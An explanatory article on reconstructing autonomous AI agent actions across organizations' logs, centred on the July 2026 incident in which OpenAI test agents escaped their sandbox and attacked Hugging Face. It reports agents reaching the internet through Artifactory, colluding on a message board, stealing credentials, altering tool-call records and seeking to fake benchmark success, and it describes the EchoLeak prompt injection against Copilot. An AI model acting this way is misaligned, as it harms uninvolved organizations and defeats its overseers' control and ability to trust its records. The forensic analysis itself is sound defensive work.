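# Reconstructing what an autonomous AI agent did across several organizations' systems

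## What has to be reconstructed, and who holds the records

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop that lets it choose actions, carry them out with tools and read the results. Companies use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers. An agent often reaches systems that its owner does not control, such as a rented computer, another company's database or a partner's file store. Each organization logs only what passes through its own systems. When something goes wrong, investigators have to collect these partial records and join them into one account of what the agent did.

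Reconstructing an agent's actions is a task for digital forensics, which collects and analyses computer data so that the findings stand up to challenge. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect agents to cross organizational boundaries more often as partners, customers and suppliers deploy their own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could list thousands of the agents' actions before it knew whose agents they were.

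### One run, from instruction to result

In an invented example with four firms, firm A, a wholesaler, runs an agent on a model rented from the model's developer. An employee types an instruction to fetch today's exchange rates and put an updated price list in the folder shared with firm D. The instruction goes to the harness, the software around the model that passes it messages, runs its tool calls and records the run. The harness adds the agent's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and any stored notes, then sends everything to the model as the context.

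The model's reply has two parts. The first is a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is text that the model writes for itself before it acts. Here the trace is a few lines noting that the prices depend on the rates, which firm C publishes. The second part is a tool call, a structured request for an action, in this case a web request to firm C's interface. The model only produces text, so the harness carries out the request inside a sandbox, an isolated, disposable computer that firm A rents from firm B. The harness appends the returned rates to the context, and the model replies with another tool call, a short script that calculates the prices and uploads the file to firm D. After the harness reports that the upload succeeded, the model writes a closing message to the employee and the loop ends.

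Firm A's harness and firm B's sandbox are separate by design. Willison (2026) calls this the external sandbox pattern, in which the code runs in the sandbox and the agent stays outside. The records of a single action are therefore split between two companies, with the command at firm A and its execution at firm B.

The transcript is the ordered record of the run, including its instructions, reasoning trace, tool calls and results. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined what the open-source assistant OpenClaw leaves on disk and rated its transcripts the richest single source of evidence. Each tool call carries an identifier, the tool's name and the arguments. The result repeats the identifier and adds the output, an error flag and the time, so an investigator can match every call to its result. But the result may not show everything the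 call did. If the upload replaced a file that firm D's staff still needed, the transcript would contain the script and a success message, and only firm D's storage log would show the loss.

### Four kinds of party

The developer trains the model. The operator runs the agent and may also be the developer, as OpenAI was in July 2026. An infrastructure provider supplies the machines, network or storage that the agent runs on or passes through. An affected organization is any organization whose systems or data the agent reached, so firm C and firm D both count in the example, even though firm C was not harmed.

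*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) examines how much these differences matter. It describes a hypothetical financial firm whose rented AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorized transaction. The firm can compare its logs, prompts and stored documents, and can rerun the components it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can test whether corrupted training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator has only the harmful outputs as evidence and reaches a much less certain conclusion.

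Their comparison leaves out the companies whose systems the agent passes through and the ones it finally reaches. These companies keep the ordinary logs of a hosting business or an online service, which can matter as much as the transcript in an agent incident.

| Party | In the example | What it normally records | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that supplies firm A's model | Requests to the model and its replies, while it retains them; the customer account; the model version; the model's weights and training data | What a tool call did on other systems, beyond the result that the harness sent back |
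| Operator | Firm A | The transcript; the agent's configuration, tools and permissions | The inside of a rented model, and often the full reasoning trace; effects elsewhere that no tool result mentioned |
| Infrastructure provider | Firm B | The customer account; when each machine started and stopped; its network connections; sometimes commands or disk snapshots | The instruction and the reasoning; what happened at the other end of a connection |
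| Affected organization | Firms C and D | Incoming requests, with time, source address and credential; changes to its own files and accounts | Who stands behind the address; the model, instruction and reasoning; what the agent did elsewhere |

These are typical holdings, and real ones are less complete. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that an investigator may have logs without the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), or weights without the training data. The operator's records have the most room for improvement. *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), from the security blog Darinor, points out that the harness handles every context before the model receives it and every tool call before it runs, so it could record them all. But Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw never permanently stores the context as the model received it.

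Sometimes only the infrastructure provider has the records that link one firm's logs to another's. *Unlocking agentic AI* (Nomitch and Reznykova, 2026) presents a sandbox service from the network company Cloudflare in which a proxy adds passwords and keys to outgoing requests, so the agent never handles them. This is good security, but it means that if firm C logs the key that came with a request, that key won't appear in firm A's transcript, and investigators will need the proxy's records to connect the two.

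### The questions a reconstruction answers

A week after the run, firm D notices the missing file. Its investigators want to know what was done, in what order, and through whose systems the agent worked. They can establish the first two for their own systems from the storage log, which shows that an upload at a certain minute, under the account firm D had given to firm A, overwrote a file of the same name. The source address in the log belongs to firm B. Firm B's customer records lead to firm A, and firm A's transcript leads to firm C, which firm D had no reason to consider.

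Investigators next have to establish which agent did it. Firm A may have had forty runs of the same model open that morning, all using the same account at firm D, so the account name does not identify which run acted. Even the model can stay unknown for some time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion into its systems from entry to clean-up but listed the language model behind it as unidentified.

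It is harder to establish on whose instruction the agent acted. Gruber and Hilgert treat this as the central question, and answering it means comparing what the agent did with what its user requested, knew or intended. They sort actions into those the user directly ordered, those the agent derived from an ambiguous order, those the agent started by itself, and those whose origin the evidence does not establish. Firm A's employee asked for a price list in a shared folder and said nothing about replacing files, so the overwriting seems to have come from the agent's interpretation of an ambiguous order. Delegation between agents makes the question harder still. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, considers a dispute in which one organization's agent hands a task to another's and harm follows. To settle the dispute, the record has to show who asked whom and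 who approved, in a form that a neutral outsider can check without trusting either side.

Investigators also look for the apparent reason for an action, and the obvious place to find it is the agent's reasoning trace. It may not be the full or real reason, because the trace is text that a model produced and may leave out what actually shaped the choice.

Finally, investigators have to establish what the evidence cannot rule out. If firm B kept no record of the sandbox's connections, nobody can be sure that the script didn't also send the price list somewhere else. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. Its criteria treat permissions as a separate item to record. In the example, a log could list every tool call that firm A's agent made and still not show whether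 the agent had permission to overwrite anything.

### How a forensic investigation proceeds

Investigators work from logs, the records that systems write as events happen. Each entry typically includes a time, an account, an address and an outcome. Investigators merge entries from several logs into a timeline, which is hard when clocks disagree and each system numbers its events differently. They also extract indicators, which are details that tie activity to one actor or incident, such as an address, a credential or a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents). For example, firm D could give firm A the hash of the uploaded price list, and firm A could then search its own files for a match.

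The standard description of the process is NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2006 as SP 800-86. It divides the work into four phases:

- *Collection*: investigators identify possible sources, acquire the data and verify that the copies match the originals. If the case may end in court, they also keep a chain of custody, the documented history of who collected, held, copied and changed each piece of evidence.
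- *Examination*: they extract what is relevant. NIST's illustration is a day's firewall log with millions of records, of which five concern the event.
- *Analysis*: they draw conclusions from what they extracted, often by linking several logs, or establish that no conclusion is possible yet.
- *Reporting*: they present the findings and the steps behind them. Where more than one explanation is plausible, NIST wants each of them considered and methodically tested.

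In NIST's example of analysis, an intrusion detection log links an event to a computer, that computer's audit log links the event to a user account, and another log on the same computer records what the account did. One organization could own all of those logs. With the agent in the four-firm example, each of these steps crosses a company boundary. NIST noted that obtaining even an internet provider's records typically requires a court order.

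NIST advises analysts to rank sources by likely value, the effort of obtaining them and volatility, meaning how soon the data will vanish, and in many cases to collect the short-lived data first. For AI systems, Dehghantanha and Homayoun class the numbers a model computes while it runs, the assembled context and data in transit as highly volatile, and operators rarely save them. A sandbox may last only minutes. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, including a second list of tool calls that could expose a doctored transcript. According to Darinor, OpenAI keeps API customers' records for 30 days by default, and does not keep them for customers with a no-retention agreement. The weights and training data last much longer, but outside investigators are least likely to get them.

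Because firm D is a week late, the sandbox is gone, and so are the runtime logs if firm A's agent works like OpenClaw. Firm A's transcript and firm B's account records remain, and the developer may still have a copy of the requests.

### Why agents are harder to trace than people

An agent is easier to investigate than a human intruder in one respect, because it can write down a reason before each command, which a human usually does not do. Most other differences make the investigation harder, and the July 2026 intrusion shows roughly how much harder.

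Many runs can act at once. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Investigators can sometimes tell human intruders apart by their habits, but runs of the same model in the same harness behave much alike, so separating them depends on identifiers recorded at the time.

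The machines are also short-lived. Hugging Face described a swarm of brief sandboxes, and such swarms are now an ordinary commercial product. A customer of the Cloudflare service can run up to 15,000 small sandboxes at once. An IP address may belong to one customer's sandbox in the morning and another's by noon, so an address without an exact time is weak evidence.

When someone uses another party's credentials, the log entries show the credentials' owner, which can lead an investigator to the wrong party. The agents harvested credentials inside Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI later identified other organizations whose publicly exposed credentials the agents had used. Human intruders also use other people's credentials, but an agent that can try thousands of actions can spread its work over more identities than a person could manage.

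An investigator may also have to reconstruct thousands of actions. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, in about 6,280 clusters. That averages one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days, with a spike on the third day. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed and led nowhere. An investigator still has to read the failures, because together they show how the agent found the route that worked. The count also depended on records from outside Hugging Face's own servers. In a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company explains that it reconstructed the actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. Hugging Face's replay of the incident labels that sandbox as a third party's. Without the sandbox's logs, the list would have been shorter by an unknown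 amount.

Finally, an agent's runs do not repeat exactly. An analyst can often rerun malicious software in a laboratory and watch it do the same thing. Gruber and Hilgert held constant everything they could and still could not make OpenClaw behave identically twice. When asked to set a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks, and these leave different traces. Gruber and Hilgert give three causes: the model's word choice is partly random, the context differs slightly between runs as stored notes change, and outside services return different answers at different times. Configuration files and folder layouts did stay the same, so part of the evidence remains predictable. But if firm A reran its price-list job twenty times, the agent might replace firm D's file in some runs and not in others. The reruns would show only what the agent tends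 to do, so firm A needs the original records to find out what it did that morning.

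## How OpenAI and Hugging Face found they were investigating the same incident

When Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 intrusion, neither it nor OpenAI knew that the agents responsible were OpenAI's. The two companies made the connection four days later, in an exchange about leaked credentials. By then, both had records that could have revealed the connection sooner.

### The intrusion in outline

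In early July OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well an agent can find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access. From 8 July agents nevertheless reached the internet through Artifactory, JFrog's software package store, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but many used Artifactory to exchange messages. On 9 July they took over an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials, source code and private data. OpenAI and Hugging Face both describe the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test.

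### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and published its disclosure on 16 July. By then its investigators had more than 17,000 logged events and suspected that the intruder's harness came from security research, but they could not name the model. They considered whether it was a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model that had none. In fact, OpenAI was testing its own models with reduced safeguards. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

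The disclosure explained the intrusion in general terms and listed no addresses, hostnames or account names. A company that wondered whether its own agents were involved would have had nothing specific to search for in its records.

Hugging Face published a much fuller timeline on 27 July. In the summary that Schneier quotes, the roughly 17,600 recovered actions, in about 6,280 clusters, run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The outside sandbox was on Modal's infrastructure, and Hugging Face retrieved some of its logs while trying to stop the intrusion. Its investigators matched the sandbox log entries to shell commands and to submissions to the test, then compared them with Hugging Face's own logs from its API and the machines that process datasets. Where the two sets of logs agreed, investigators had records of both the agent sending a command and Hugging Face receiving it.

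Without the outside logs, Hugging Face could have learned little about more than a quarter of the agents' actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals as 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. OpenAI dates the first release of internal data by a Hugging Face production machine to 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the 4,914 actions of the first two days came before the agents had got anything out of those machines.

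The 17,600 figure is a minimum because Hugging Face counted only what it could recover. OpenAI found that agents also relayed requests through Artifactory and public web services, and those requests could bypass the sandbox on Modal.

### How OpenAI read its early signals

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, traces agents' misuse of Artifactory back to 20 April, the date it gives for the first file they wrote there. On 12 May an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note asking whether any other agent had it, and other agents began finding and answering such notes. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, and also saw some forbidden internet access.

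Security staff became involved a month later, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, which is a scan of many machines for services that accept connections. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. This diagnosis was largely right, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. The alert may have seemed less serious than it was because scanning is normal in a test of hacking ability.

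A week later the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory, and it went down late on 4 July. When responders investigated the next day, they found an unauthorized user account, unfamiliar repositories and add-ons that could run commands. They concluded that someone had gained administrator control. They took the system offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July OpenAI had a rebuilt copy running and reported the flaw to JFrog. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

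OpenAI had therefore found the break-in and repaired the flaw behind it, but had not dealt with the agents' ability to cooperate. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why the messages mattered when the evaluations restarted. But responders had identified the board eight days earlier. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

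OpenAI told METR that the repair, which involved moving to a new copy of Artifactory, had also erased the messages on the old board. METR received one transcript from before the move and saw no board activity from between 26 June and 6 July. Some messages may survive in the storage OpenAI preserved, but METR's account of the agents' behaviour effectively starts on 7 July.

OpenAI's next chance to discover the connection came on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same date. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates the contact to 16 July. OpenAI was asking as a possible victim of an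 intrusion by its own agents, and a question about customer data gave neither company a reason to compare logs.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests that accounts associated with Artifactory had made to the systems that manage identities and permissions. Responders linked the requests to ExploitGym and began stopping its runs at 17:37. The alert contained no sign of a connection with Hugging Face. The agents were now attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI treats that activity as separate from the events that led to the intrusion.

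However, material from earlier runs remained. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one test that day, a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left and used it to create a new administrator credential. An investigator who looked only at that run would not have known where the key came from.

In OpenAI's account, the link to Hugging Face emerged on Monday 20 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* relays a report that investigators found evidence in internal logs over the preceding weekend, 18 and 19 July. The two accounts are compatible because that evidence concerned the escape from the test environment.

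### The match of 20 July

Responders soon discovered that an earlier ExploitGym run had involved a file stored publicly on the platform of another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They analysed the file and identified a single account on that platform that agents had used to store tools, credentials and the results of their requests. The account belonged to an uninvolved user whose credentials had leaked. OpenAI preserved the files and arranged for them to be removed from public view.

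On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could rotate them (replace them and disable the old ones). Hugging Face replied that it had already rotated two of them while responding to the intrusion it had disclosed on 16 July. OpenAI's agents had therefore acquired the same credentials that Hugging Face knew an intruder had taken.

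Hugging Face then supplied two more matches from its own investigation, the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same account at Organization 1. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably involved and announced this publicly the next day. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that OpenAI had not realized its evaluation was connected to the breach until this exchange with Hugging Face.

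A shared credential is fairly weak evidence, because two unrelated intruders can obtain the same one. OpenAI concluded from it only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The account at Organization 1 made this more likely, although its login details had leaked too and someone else could have used them. The hostname was more specific, since it belonged to a single server, which OpenAI already knew its agents had misused. Two separate incidents would be very unlikely to share all three details.

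Hugging Face may have had evidence of OpenAI's involvement for some time without being able to recognize it. METR found that on 10 July Hugging Face had rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was a customer, so its servers would normally appear in Hugging Face's logs. The server's hostname became strong evidence once OpenAI could explain what had happened on the machine.

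### Five accounts of the incident

Hugging Face and OpenAI have published the longest accounts of the events. METR wrote a third with Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, after working at OpenAI's offices with data that OpenAI supplied. The other two, which are much shorter, are JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), on the flaws in Artifactory, and Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, on the application that the agents used as a base. OpenAI had by far the most data. *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* (Losey, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of more than seven billion logs.

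| Account | Sources | Dates covered | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 27 July | Agent logs from the sandbox on Modal; its own platform logs; contributions from OpenAI | 9 to 13 July | About 17,600 actions by "the agent"; five datasets were the only customer content reached |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Monitoring alerts, Artifactory records, transcripts, files from the staging account | 20 April to late July | Two models involved; early signals missed; how the match came about |
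| METR with Redwood Research, 26 August | A copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, all from OpenAI | 26 June to 13 July, almost entirely from 7 July | About 1,200 agents on the board, some 700 of them in the attack; their apparent reasons |
| JFrog, 27 July, updated 5 August | OpenAI's reports of the flaws; its own work on the software | The reporting and repair of the flaws | Previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, which JFrog fixed for all customers |
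| Modal, after 27 July | Not stated | The use of the customer's application; no dates given | The application was open to anyone; Modal's platform and its isolation between customers held |

Agreement between OpenAI and METR is weaker evidence than it may appear, because both relied on OpenAI's records. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or set out to verify it. Hugging Face's timeline is a better check on either account because the logs behind it came from other machines, although it is not fully independent, since OpenAI contributed to it.

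Those logs support METR's timeline of the attack's activity. Hugging Face recovered the most actions for 11 July, and METR, which had to reconstruct the times of posts, found that the message board was also busiest that day. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face recovered about half as many actions for that day as for the day before. METR also read transcripts from 13 July in which agents noted that their credentials no longer worked, which fits Hugging Face's account of when it shut them out.

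The starting times match less closely. The first action Hugging Face recovered is from 02:28 UTC on 9 July. In OpenAI's list of events, the application on Modal first appears at 03:32, and the agents first ran code there at 08:30. The application was built to run code that people submitted, so Hugging Face may have counted earlier submissions that OpenAI did not regard as part of the attack.

A more important disagreement is about motive. Hugging Face inferred from the logs that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also writes that its agents were looking for answers. METR concluded from the reasoning traces and messages that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many already considered their tasks impossible and were looking for a way to make a false success look genuine. Searching for test files fits both explanations, so Hugging Face could not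 have settled the question from its logs.

### One agent or 1,200

Hugging Face knew by 27 July that more than one model had taken part. But the opening of its timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes one autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models. A month later, METR reported hundreds of attackers. The accounts differ mostly because Hugging Face and METR had different records.

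Much of the activity reached Hugging Face through the single base on Modal. The logs on Modal recorded commands, but investigators could not tell from a command which of several hundred runs had issued it. At Hugging Face, they saw the base's address or a stolen credential, and different agents could share both. The agents also passed on tools and discoveries through the message board, so one could continue where another had stopped, and from outside their activity looked like a single intruder making steady progress.

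According to METR, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return internal data, and a second agent repeated the result and shared it. That afternoon, a third agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's machines. These steps appear as consecutive stages of one intrusion in Hugging Face's logs but are spread across three separate runs in OpenAI's transcripts.

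The security company HiddenLayer had even less evidence. Its report *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes 544 files and other objects that the company's researchers catalogued from two public repositories used in the attack. They noticed much repeated work, including one procedure that the intruder had written from scratch at least three times. They thought the repetition could have come from a single agent with a poor memory, sandboxes that kept resetting, or many instances working in parallel, but they could not tell which from the files alone.

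METR could separate the agents because OpenAI had a transcript for each run. OpenAI also had a copy of the main message board, where agents signed their posts with names they had made up. Long files were split across hundreds or thousands of entries each, so METR reassembled the roughly 1.2 million relevant entries into more than 70,000 messages and files. It then traced messages to the runs that had written and read them. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells.

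The figures of 1,200 and 700 are estimates for agents that used this board. OpenAI chose most of the transcripts by searching for the board's location, so the count could miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without visiting the board. To test the coverage, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the run that wrote each one. It concluded that its set included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant board activity. However, many transcripts were missing some of their contents, and about 7% contained tool-call records that agents had altered.

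Whether the intruder was one agent or 700 affects what investigators have to explain. If there was one, they need to find a single decision to attack and follow its consequences. In METR's account, hundreds of runs joined separately, many after reading requests from other agents, and each run's transcript may show why it joined. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours took part once the attack began. Investigators could not have learned from Hugging Face's logs how readily the agents joined, or that some were assigning work to others.

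### What only one party could establish

Only OpenAI could identify the models and the test they were taking, and explain how the agents had left its network. Hugging Face's timeline mentions a package proxy without naming it. JFrog, which had learned of the flaws from OpenAI, named Artifactory in its post of 27 July, and OpenAI named it publicly the next day. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cites the omission from Hugging Face's timeline as a reason why every organization involved needs to publish what it knows. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services during the incident. It said it would continue to notify the services' owners, who might otherwise not have known that an agent was behind the activity.

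Hugging Face was best placed to determine what the agents had reached on its systems. OpenAI's transcripts could show data returned to an agent, but an agent may copy files without displaying them, and some transcripts were incomplete. Investigators had to examine Hugging Face's own systems to conclude that the agents had accessed no other customer content. OpenAI also could not have known from its files that Hugging Face had already rotated the two credentials.

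After Hugging Face's timeline named Modal, the company explained that the agents had not escaped from a customer's container into the wider platform. Its technology chief, Akshat Bubna, says in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) that the customer had published an interface that let anyone run code in its sandboxes. Hugging Face amended its timeline on 29 July to make clear that Modal's infrastructure was not compromised. An outsider with only the agent's logs could easily have mistaken control of one customer's container for a breach of Modal.

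JFrog could confirm that the flaws were real and that other customers needed the fix, but OpenAI was running its own copy of Artifactory. JFrog detects and repairs problems directly on the cloud service it operates, while for private installations it depends much more on what customers report. In this case, the customer also operated the agents.

Several of the most useful records survived largely by luck. Hugging Face's count depends heavily on logs from a machine that belonged to neither it nor OpenAI. Hugging Face obtained these logs because its effort to stop the intrusion led it to the machine, and it recovered only part of them.

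METR's counts had a firmer basis because OpenAI had kept transcripts of the test runs. But the tests had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the message board allowed investigators to find the relevant ones and connect them. The agents had written their messages as folder names in Artifactory's cache, and nobody had designed the board as a record. The cache still held the messages when OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. By then, agents had gained enough control of the surrounding systems to delete or change entries. METR thought it unlikely that they had done so to any important extent, but could not rule it out.

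Luck also played a part in connecting the two investigations. OpenAI found the staging account while following up the alert of 19 July, which came from the agents' later activity against OpenAI itself. If the agents had stopped when Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, they would not have triggered that alert. Hugging Face would still have had the hostname of OpenAI's server, but someone there would have had to notice it and ask OpenAI what its agents had been doing.

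## What developers and operators need to record, and for how long

METR could tell hundreds of agents apart because OpenAI had kept their transcripts. What a harness saves depends on choices the operator makes before anything goes wrong. Investigators call this preparation forensic readiness. Gruber and Hilgert warn that a lack of it may hinder reliable investigations when an agent has full control of a computer.

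### What to save at each step of a run

For a run such as firm A's price-list job, a useful record would contain the following:

| Step | What to save | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Run identifier; who or what started the run; the original instruction | Who asked for what? |
| Set-up | Exact model version and settings; harness version; tool definitions; permissions | Which agent was it, and what could it do? |
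| Each model call | The full context, with stored notes and retrieved documents | What information did the model receive? |
| Each reply | The reasoning trace as the developer returned it; the tool call with all its arguments | What did the agent choose to do, and what reason did it write down? |
| Approval | The approver, the time and the text the approver saw, or the rule that let the call through | Did anyone authorize this action? |
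| Execution | Machine identifier; network address; fingerprint of the credential; start and end times | Which entries in other organizations' logs belong to this action? |
| Result | The raw output and error codes; where possible, the state of the affected file or account before and after | What did the action change? |
| Delegation | Identifiers of the parent run and any child runs, with the task each child received | Which agent's decision led to this action? |
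| End | The closing message; why the run stopped; files it left behind | What did the user learn, and what remained? |

Several of these items can be useless later if the operator saves them in the wrong form. A model name such as "latest" may refer to a different model next month, so the harness should save the exact version. It should also save settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. A link to firm C's exchange rates will lead to new rates tomorrow, so the record should include the rates themselves.

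The context needs to be saved separately from the transcript because the harness reassembles it for every model call. The harness may add stored notes that somebody has since edited, and in a long run it may replace older material with a summary. An investigator with only the transcript would have to guess what the summary left out.

A record of an approval needs to include the wording of the request. If firm A's employee had clicked "allow" on a request to upload a price list, that click would not prove that they had agreed to replace a file. Wang and colleagues count permissions as recorded only if the log contains the scope or privilege that determined whether the agent could act; the agent's identity alone is not enough.

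Credentials need more care, because anyone who reads a key in a log can use it. The harness can instead record a hash of the key, called a fingerprint. Firm D can hash its own copy of the key and check whether the two hashes match, without either firm sending the key to the other. This works for API keys because they are long and random. An attacker could discover a short password by hashing millions of guesses until one matched, so the operator should record an account name instead of a short password's hash. If a proxy adds the key to outgoing requests, the proxy has to record the fingerprint.

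The proxy is one option for where to place the recorder. Wang and colleagues distinguish recorders built into the agent's software from those that intercept traffic at its boundary. A built-in recorder can save the context and the reasoning trace, while one at the boundary can capture requests made by a running script, which may never appear in the tool result. An operator needs both kinds to fill in every row of the table.

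Firm A's record of the upload to firm D might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

```json
{
  "run_id": "A-2026-11-12-0417",
  "parent_run_id": null,
  "child_run_ids": [],
  "step": 2,
  "started_by": "employee-221",
  "model": "example-model-2026-09-30",
  "settings": {"temperature": 0.7, "seed": null},
  "harness_version": "3.8.1",
  "context": ["sha256:51c0...", "sha256:9e7d...", "sha256:b24f..."],
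  "reasoning_trace": "sha256:07aa...",
  "tool_call": {
    "id": "call_02",
    "tool": "run_script",
    "arguments": "sha256:c81e..."
  },
  "approval": {"type": "standing rule", "rule": "upload to folder D"},
  "credential_fingerprint": "sha256:4d19...",
  "machine": "B-sandbox-88213",
  "source_address": "203.0.113.24",
  "started_at": "2026-11-12T08:14:07.312Z",
  "ended_at": "2026-11-12T08:14:09.847Z",
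  "result": {"exit_code": 0, "raw_output": "sha256:e6b3..."}
}
```

Most of the hashes point to text that firm A stores separately, so the firm needs only one copy of anything that appears in many contexts. The address, the times and the credential's fingerprint let firm D find the matching entry in its own log. The approval field shows that a standing rule allowed uploads and that nobody looked at this upload.

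Like the transcript, this record does not show that the upload replaced a file. If the agent had used a dedicated upload tool, the harness could have checked the folder first and saved the state of any file with the same name. It cannot do this for a script, because it cannot identify in advance what the script will access or change. Giving agents narrow tools therefore improves an operator's records as well as its control over them.

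### Why outputs alone are not enough

If firm A had saved only the run's outputs, it would have a spreadsheet and a message to the employee. Neither would show where the exchange rates came from, which script ran or what the agent had read beforehand.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on accident investigation in aviation and other industries to sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer trained the model and built the software around it. Contextual factors include an unclear task, a faulty tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, though the term does not imply that it thinks like a person. One incident can have causes in all three groups.

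Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak as their case study. This flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, let an attacker send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories showed that Copilot's software had failed to filter the malicious input and the harmful output. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own, or had recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. A developer might fix the mistake by marking untrusted text more clearly, but knowing compliance would point to a problem in how the model was trained to respond.

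To decide between the two, investigators would need the email as Copilot took it in, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning trace, and documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the repair. The developer or the operator holds all of this, and very little of it appears in the final output.

### Why a rerun cannot replace the record

OpenClaw showed that agents do not reliably repeat their actions when rerun, so an operator that saves fewer records cannot count on a rerun to answer later questions.

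Even a small chance of variation at each step makes a long run unlikely to repeat exactly. If each step has a 99% chance of turning out as it did the first time, independently of the others, a 100-step run has about a 37% chance of repeating in full (0.99^100). A 1,000-step run has about a one in 23,000 chance (0.99^1000). Real steps are not independent. An early difference changes everything the model reads afterwards, which usually makes an exact repeat even less likely.

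By the time firm D complains, the developer may also have withdrawn the model version.

Reruns can still help test explanations. An investigator could remove a suspicious email from the saved context, run the model many times with and without it, and compare how often the harmful action follows. This requires the original context, so Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the complete inputs, along with the model version and settings. They also recommend secure access for investigators who need to examine the model itself.

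### What Ezell and colleagues propose, and what OpenTelemetry standardizes

Analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Ezell and colleagues' paper is one of the few that connect possible causes to specific records. It separates what belongs in an incident report from what developers and operators should keep for investigators.

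The report would contain redacted logs, the exact model and system versions, non-sensitive settings, and a description of each tool. Separately, developers and operators would by default keep complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, along with times, anonymized user and session identifiers, and location data.

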